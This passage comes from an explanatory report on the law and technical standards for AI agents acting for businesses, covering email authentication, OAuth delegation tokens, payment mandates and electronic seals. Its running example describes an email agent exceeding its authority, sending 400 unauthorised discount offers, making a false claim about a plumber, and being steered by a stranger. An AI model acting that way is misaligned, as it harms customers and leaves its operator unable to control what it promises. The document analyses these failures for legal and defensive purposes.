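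An American firm would not have needed consent for the 400 emails, but the emails would have violated CAN-SPAM without a postal address and a way to opt out. In theory, the penalties could exceed $20 million. The FTC would struggle to show that the firm knew about emails its agent sent at 1 a.m., but would have a much stronger case if the manager saw them in the morning and let the agent continue. If the agent had instead phoned 400 people with an AI voice and without the necessary consent, those people could have claimed a total of $200,000 under the TCPA, or up to $600,000 if the violations were willful.

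## What identity and authorization standards could prove

Before renewing, a cautious customer of the heating firm might have wanted proof of which business the agent acted for, what that business allowed it to do, and whether the permission was still valid. If the dispute later went to court, she would also have to prove exactly what the agent sent. Existing technology can usually show which business an email came from and often what the email contained. It is poor at showing what the sender had permission to promise, which matters most on the agency view.

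Most attempts to do better rely on digital signatures. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

### Email authentication

Mail providers already run three checks on incoming email. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a business publish a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a digital signature to each message, and the business publishes the public key that verifies it. But a message can pass either check for a domain the recipient never sees, so DMARC checks that the domain that passed matches the one in the "From" line. DMARC also lets the domain's owner ask other providers to quarantine or reject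 messages that fail.

DMARC is already widely used. Since 2024, Gmail has required it of anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released a revised version on its formal standards track on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

In the revised text, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) explain that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain for that message. They exclude the message's content, look-alike domains and misleading display names from its scope. DMARC also ignores the part of the address before the @ sign, so it cannot distinguish a firm's deliveries address from its sales address. That limits its value to the heating firm, whose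 best argument against apparent authority was that it used the address for deliveries.

All 400 of the firm's emails would pass DMARC, even if a stranger had steered the agent. An impostor could also pass by registering a domain one letter different from the firm's and setting up DMARC for it. Emails that forge the firm's exact domain would normally fail, but some legitimate messages also fail, as Herr and Levine acknowledge, so failure does not prove forgery.

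DKIM can also help a customer in court. Its signature normally covers the body of the email, so a customer who keeps the original message can show, with evidence much harder to fake than a screenshot, that the 40% figure was there when the email left the firm's mail provider.

### A delegated token, field by field

OAuth is a standard that lets someone give a program access to an online account without giving it the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a token can name both the account holder and whoever is acting for them.

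Suppose the heating firm's mail provider issues its agent a token at 12:30 a.m., half an hour before the agent sends the 400 emails.

| Field | Value in the example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The mail provider's login server | Who vouches for the token |
| Subject (`sub`) | The firm's customer service account | Whose rights the agent is using |
| Actor (`act`) | The vendor's email agent | Which software is using them |
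| Scope (`scope`) | Read mail, send mail | What the agent may do |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 1:30 a.m. | When the token stops working |

The provider can issue a token without the optional actor field, which lets the agent impersonate the account. Jones and colleagues describe the agent and the account as "indistinguishable" in that context. If the token includes the field, the provider's records can show that the agent, not an employee, sent a message. Such a record might have settled whether the start-up's founder or the "browser AI agent" sent Zoho the rival bid.

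The token's expiry time did not stop the emails, because the agent sent them at 1:00 a.m., while the token was still valid. Expiry may not stop an agent later either, since software often obtains a new token automatically when the old one runs out. A short expiry time mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. To stop the firm's own agent, somebody has to withdraw its access, as the staff did at 9:40.

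Scope is the weakest field. Each service defines its own scopes, and a mail provider defines ones that its servers can enforce. A server can easily enforce "send mail" because it can detect when a program tries to send something, but "no refunds" is hard to enforce because the server does not have the firm's prices or interpret what the firm's emails promise. The token therefore permits the agent to send any email, including one the firm has forbidden.

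A newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A server can count recipients, so the firm could use the extension to limit the agent to 20 an hour if the mail provider supported such a limit. The firm could also write "no discounts", but to enforce that rule the server would have to recognize that "renew for £540" is a discount on a £900 plan and that "your engineer will arrive by 5:40" is not. That would probably take another language model, which would make errors of its own.

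The customers could not have learned what the agent was allowed to do from even a perfectly scoped token, because the agent presents the token to the mail provider and the customers receive only the email.

### Credentials that a recipient could check

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for online services to check who authorized an agent and what it is allowed to do. A person logs in through an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms users' identities to other websites. The person then registers the agent there and signs a delegation token, which refers to two other tokens, one identifying the person and one the agent. The delegation token can set out the agent's task and limits, when the permission expires, and where to check whether the person has revoked it. Any service that trusts the provider can verify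 all of this before dealing with the agent.

The proposal covers who the agent's principal is, what the agent is permitted to do and whether that permission is still valid. A token can also include an address for logging the agent's actions, which would help prove what the agent sent.

South and colleagues accept that setting limits on an agent is the hard part. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a formal rule, such as one that makes a folder read-only, but formal rules suit lists of files and tools better than open-ended tasks. Plain English can describe such tasks, but people and models may interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently. They recommend using formal rules to restrict which resources the agent can use. A language model can translate plain instructions into those rules for a person to review.

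At the heating firm, the manager might write, "Answer delivery questions and stay away from prices." The model could turn that into permission to open delivery records but not the promotions folder or the customer list. The agent then could not have attached the spreadsheet or found last year's promotion. It could still have invented a discount for a customer who wrote to it.

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led two related papers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about the system and who is accountable for it. The broader *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) covers shared systems for tracing agents' actions to people, governing how agents deal with each other, and detecting and undoing harm. An identifier would be most useful to someone who receives a harmful message from an agent with no obvious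 owner, unlike the heating firm's customers, who already knew whom to complain to.

*Provable Authority*, a proposal from October 2026, comes closer to what a lawyer means by authority. A company would keep a single up-to-date record of what each of its staff and AI agents may commit it to. Before each transaction, the system would check that the agent's permission was current, reserve the amount against the agent's limits, and issue a single-use credential. If the company allowed £1,000 of discounts a day, the system would approve two discounts of £360 and refuse a third.

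Other projects focus on identifying the business. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identification codes, among the organizations working on the gap between an agent's identity and its authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet, which would let companies identify themselves, sign and seal documents, exchange official records with authorities and each other, and show who may represent them. A boiler manufacturer could use it to check what a human buyer is authorized to do, and the same method could plausibly work for an AI agent.

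### Standards work in 2026

The main standards bodies were still at an early stage in late 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that South and colleagues build on, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper covers authentication, authorization and security for AI agents (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025)). A group at the foundation later described it as "a call to action" in its reply to a NIST consultation (OpenID Foundation (2026)).

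One of the foundation's existing standards, described in *AI Identity* (2026), could already help the heating firm. An agent requests permission from the identity provider, the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the agent receives a token only after the user approves. If the firm had required this for any email to more than 20 people, the 1 a.m. mailing would have waited until the manager woke up. A discount offered to one customer would not have triggered the prompt, though, unless something recognized it as a discount.

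NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans to demonstrate the technology (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In September, NIST finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post, followed in October. The project was still collecting comments in November (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

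A claimant could use some of this material before NIST finishes. The August post warns against giving an agent an employee's own login, long-lived keys, or broad access. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post is not binding, but on the care view it is evidence of what security specialists considered good practice in 2026.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and does not define new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from approval as a standard.

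Other drafts deal with chains of delegation. The heating firm's agent might pass a task to the vendor's marketing agent, which might call a third company's software. OAuth can list them all by nesting one actor field inside another, but Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only, so a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. That version of the draft expired on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats that disclose different amounts of the chain.

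A reliable chain would matter most to supporters of shared responsibility. If it showed that a third company's software had written the offer, the firm and its vendor would know where to look for the cause, and the firm would know which company's contract to check.

### Signed payment mandates

Proof of authority is most developed for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates to record what a user has authorized an agent to buy. An open mandate sets conditions before anyone knows the exact purchase. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, it becomes a closed mandate at checkout and records authorization for a specific amount and purchase. A hash, a short code computed from the transaction's details, links the mandate to the purchase. If somebody changes the price by a penny, the code no longer matches.

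Suppose the heating firm's manager signs an open mandate for up to £500 of spare parts a month from the boiler manufacturer. If the agent orders £180 of valves, the closed mandate shows the manufacturer that the firm authorized the purchase, and the firm could hardly deny it later. If the agent orders £60,000 of boilers, the manufacturer's software will find that no mandate covers the order. A manufacturer that ships them anyway is in much the same position as one that skips an agreed security code.

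This works because a payment has a price, a payee and a list of goods that software can compare with a limit. It helps less with the 400 emails, because the firm was selling. A customer's mandate to pay £540 would prove what she agreed to pay, but not that the firm's agent had permission to offer that price. A checkout total of £540 from the firm's own system would give her strong evidence against the firm, while a total of £900 would alert her to the problem before she paid.

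Google no longer controls AP2 alone. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, announced that Google had contributed the protocol to it (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance's payments working group, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, is now developing AP2 together with a related Mastercard system. In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google said it wanted the protocol to stay independent of any one platform. A separate group at the alliance, first chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate other tasks to agents. In August, NIST described the alliance's work on agent credentials as still in its early phases.

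Researchers are also still strengthening AP2. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds protection against replay, in which somebody presents the same mandate twice.

The largest usage figure comes from a different protocol, x402, which lets an agent pay for data or online services directly in digital currency. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase counted more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June 2026. The figure does not show how many of those payments came with proof of what a person had authorized.

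### Whether a recipient has to check

Suppose the heating firm publishes a signed statement on its website that its email assistant may not agree prices or discounts. Any program can read the statement, but a customer accepts the 40% offer without checking it. She can claim the £360 only if the law still protects her belief that the agent had authority.

South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need for apparent authority, because the recipient can confirm the agent's permission instead of relying on appearances. This helps when the recipient checks, but the credential is itself something the business has shown the recipient, so a lawyer could treat it as strong evidence of apparent authority. The paper does not settle what happens when the recipient could have checked but did not.

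#### The case for protecting her

Company law has dealt with a similar problem. English judges once treated anyone who dealt with a company as knowing its registered constitution, because anyone could inspect it. Few people did, and the rule defeated claims made by people who had acted honestly. Under section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, a person who deals with a company in good faith need not ask whether its constitution limits the directors' powers. EU company law likewise prevents a company from relying on such limits against outsiders "even if they have been disclosed".

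These rules concern directors, so they do not apply directly to a clerk or an email agent. But they show that legislators considered and rejected the argument that people should have checked a public record. It would be strange to expect more of a householder reading a renewal email than of a bank lending to a company.

She can also point out that reasonable householders do not look up a company's agent permissions before accepting a discount. If businesses could avoid honoring their agents' promises by publishing a file that nobody reads, they would all publish one, and the file would work as the general disclaimer that Hinojosa opposes.

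#### The case for making her check

Other rules do put the burden on the recipient. Under section 25 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a signature "by procuration", meaning on someone else's behalf, "operates as notice that the agent has but a limited authority to sign". The principal is bound only if the agent stayed within the actual limits of that authority. In *Jacobs v Morris* (1902), an agent borrowed money under a power of attorney that did not allow it. The lenders knew about the document but had not read it, and the Court of Appeal held that the principal was not bound.

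German law gives public registers more force. A merchant can grant a trusted employee a broad power called *Prokura*, and must enter it in the commercial register. Once the merchant has registered and published its withdrawal, outsiders generally have to accept that the power has ended, whether or not they checked the register. For the first 15 days, this doesn't apply to someone who neither knew nor should have known about the withdrawal.

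Under English law, a person who fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made also cannot rely on apparent authority, as the Privy Council confirmed in *East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019). As checks become quicker and easier, a court could expect more of them. A manufacturer whose ordering system can check an agent's limits in a fraction of a second has little excuse for shipping £60,000 worth of boilers without checking.

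#### Where the line might fall

The answer probably depends on how the limit reached the recipient. In *Jacobs v Morris*, the lenders knew that a document defined the agent's powers. A limit that arrives with the message, or that the recipient's own software displays, is like that document, while a file elsewhere on the firm's website is more like the old company constitution.

How much checking a court could fairly expect also depends on the recipient. The manufacturer deals in large sums and could agree in advance to check every order, much as a bank's customer agrees to a security procedure. A householder has no ordering system to do this. DMARC protects her only because her mail provider runs it for her, and a check on an agent's authority would have to work the same way before a court could fairly expect her to rely on it. NIST similarly says of security in general that, in consumer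 settings, the secure option must also be the easy one.

South and colleagues compare their framework to the security procedures in the American statute UETA. The comparison is only partly right, because UETA's rule on errors applies only when the parties have agreed to use a procedure. A credential that the firm publishes without the other party's agreement does not meet that condition, so an American householder who ignored it would keep her rights under that rule.

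Publishing an agent's permissions also creates a risk for the business if it doesn't keep them accurate. Suppose the firm's credential allows discounts of up to 50% until midnight, and the manager tells the vendor at 5 p.m. to stop all discounts. If nobody updates the credential and the agent offers 40% off at 8 p.m., a customer whose software checked the credential has an even stronger claim than one who relied on the email alone.

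### Qualified electronic seals

EU law already gives a defined legal effect to one kind of digital proof, the electronic seal, which is an organization's equivalent of a signature. A company uses it to show that a document came from the company and that nobody has changed it. Under Article 35 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified seal carries a presumption of "integrity of the data and of correctness of the origin". To create a qualified seal, a company needs a certificate from a supervised provider and a secure device. The UK kept this presumption in its own version.

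If the heating firm had sealed the emails, a court would presume that they came from the firm and that the 40% figure had not been altered. The firm would have to produce evidence to show otherwise. On the tool view, a message from the firm's systems is generally the firm's own, so the presumption would establish most of what the customer needs to prove.

The presumption does not establish that anyone authorized the agent to offer 40%, or that the customer reasonably thought someone had. It also does not stop the firm from relying on mistake.

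A seal's value therefore depends on what the firm checks before applying it. If the agent can seal everything it writes, the firm will send 400 sealed errors. The firm could instead have separate software seal an offer only if it matches the current price list. The 40% offer would then go out without a seal, and a regular business customer that had only received sealed offers before would have reason to question it.

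Ordinary seals and signatures also have some value. Under the same article, a court may not refuse to consider a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or does not meet the requirements for a qualified one, but the person relying on it has more to prove. EU law also has a presumption for qualified registered delivery, an electronic version of recorded post, that covers who sent and received the data and the date and time. Those times could show whether a customer accepted the heating firm's offer before its 9 a.m. retraction reached her.

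### Promises outside the permission list

An agent can promise a discount that the checkout later refuses, as the dispute over the chatbot's 80% code showed. The scheme in *Provable Authority* would not prevent such a promise, because the agent would need a credential to apply a discount but not to write "you'll get 40% off" in an email.

A business can narrow this gap by changing what counts as an offer. Its agent could write freely about deliveries, while the pricing system filled in and signed a template for every price. Each email could tell customers that only a signed price is an offer. A court would be more likely to give effect to that notice than to a file on a website. Some customers would still believe the agent if it wrote "ignore the usual price box, this is a special deal".

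The system would not cover false statements about anything other than price. For example, no permission list could have stopped the agent from telling a customer that a local plumber had lost his license.

### Steered agents with valid credentials

NIST points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, and recommends methods that also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key. With these methods, a thief who steals only the agent's token can't use it.

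A stranger who manipulates a firm's agent into sending a message doesn't need to steal its credentials. The agent sends the message with its own token and key, so every check succeeds.

Valid credentials would make it harder for the firm to treat the offer as a forgery, because they would be strong evidence that its own agent sent the emails through access the firm had granted.

Limits still help, because they apply no matter who is directing the agent. South and colleagues give this as a main reason for restricting resources, since an agent that a stranger has tricked still cannot use what its permissions exclude. A mandate capped at £500 for spare parts would stop the £60,000 boiler order even if a stranger had caused it.

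For transactions above the cap, a system could ask the manager to approve the exact purchase on her phone. Frequent requests would again lead people to approve without reading. NIST compares this problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one.

### Privacy costs

A system that can prove who is behind every message also produces a record of who deals with whom. In the OpenID design, the identity provider handles each login, so it could see which services a person's agent uses and when. South and colleagues warn that this could allow "extensive behavioral profiling". Checking whether a permission is still valid can also reveal what a person does. If a customer's mail program checked the heating firm's agent's permission with the provider each time she opened an email, the provider could learn when she read it.

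The privacy risk is greater for the heating firm's employees than for the firm, whose name is already on the email. A token that names the office manager as the person who authorized the agent would disclose her identity to everyone who receives the token. Jones and colleagues advise including only the data a token needs, and suggest that a pseudonym may sometimes be enough. The firm could name a role instead, such as "customer service manager", and keep its own record of who held it.

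A more serious concern is that people using their own assistants could no longer compare prices anonymously if every shop required an agent to prove whom it represented. South and colleagues suggest giving an agent a different identifier for each service it deals with, so that the services cannot combine their records. Verifiable credentials, another signed format, can let someone disclose a single fact, such as the agent's £600 spending limit, and keep the rest private.

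Separate identifiers also make patterns of failure harder to see. If one vendor's agent sent wrong offers for 50 heating firms, a shared identifier for the software would help a regulator connect the cases. That identifier would not have to identify the customers the agent writes to, so a system could use one identifier for the vendor's product and separate ones for the people who deal with it.
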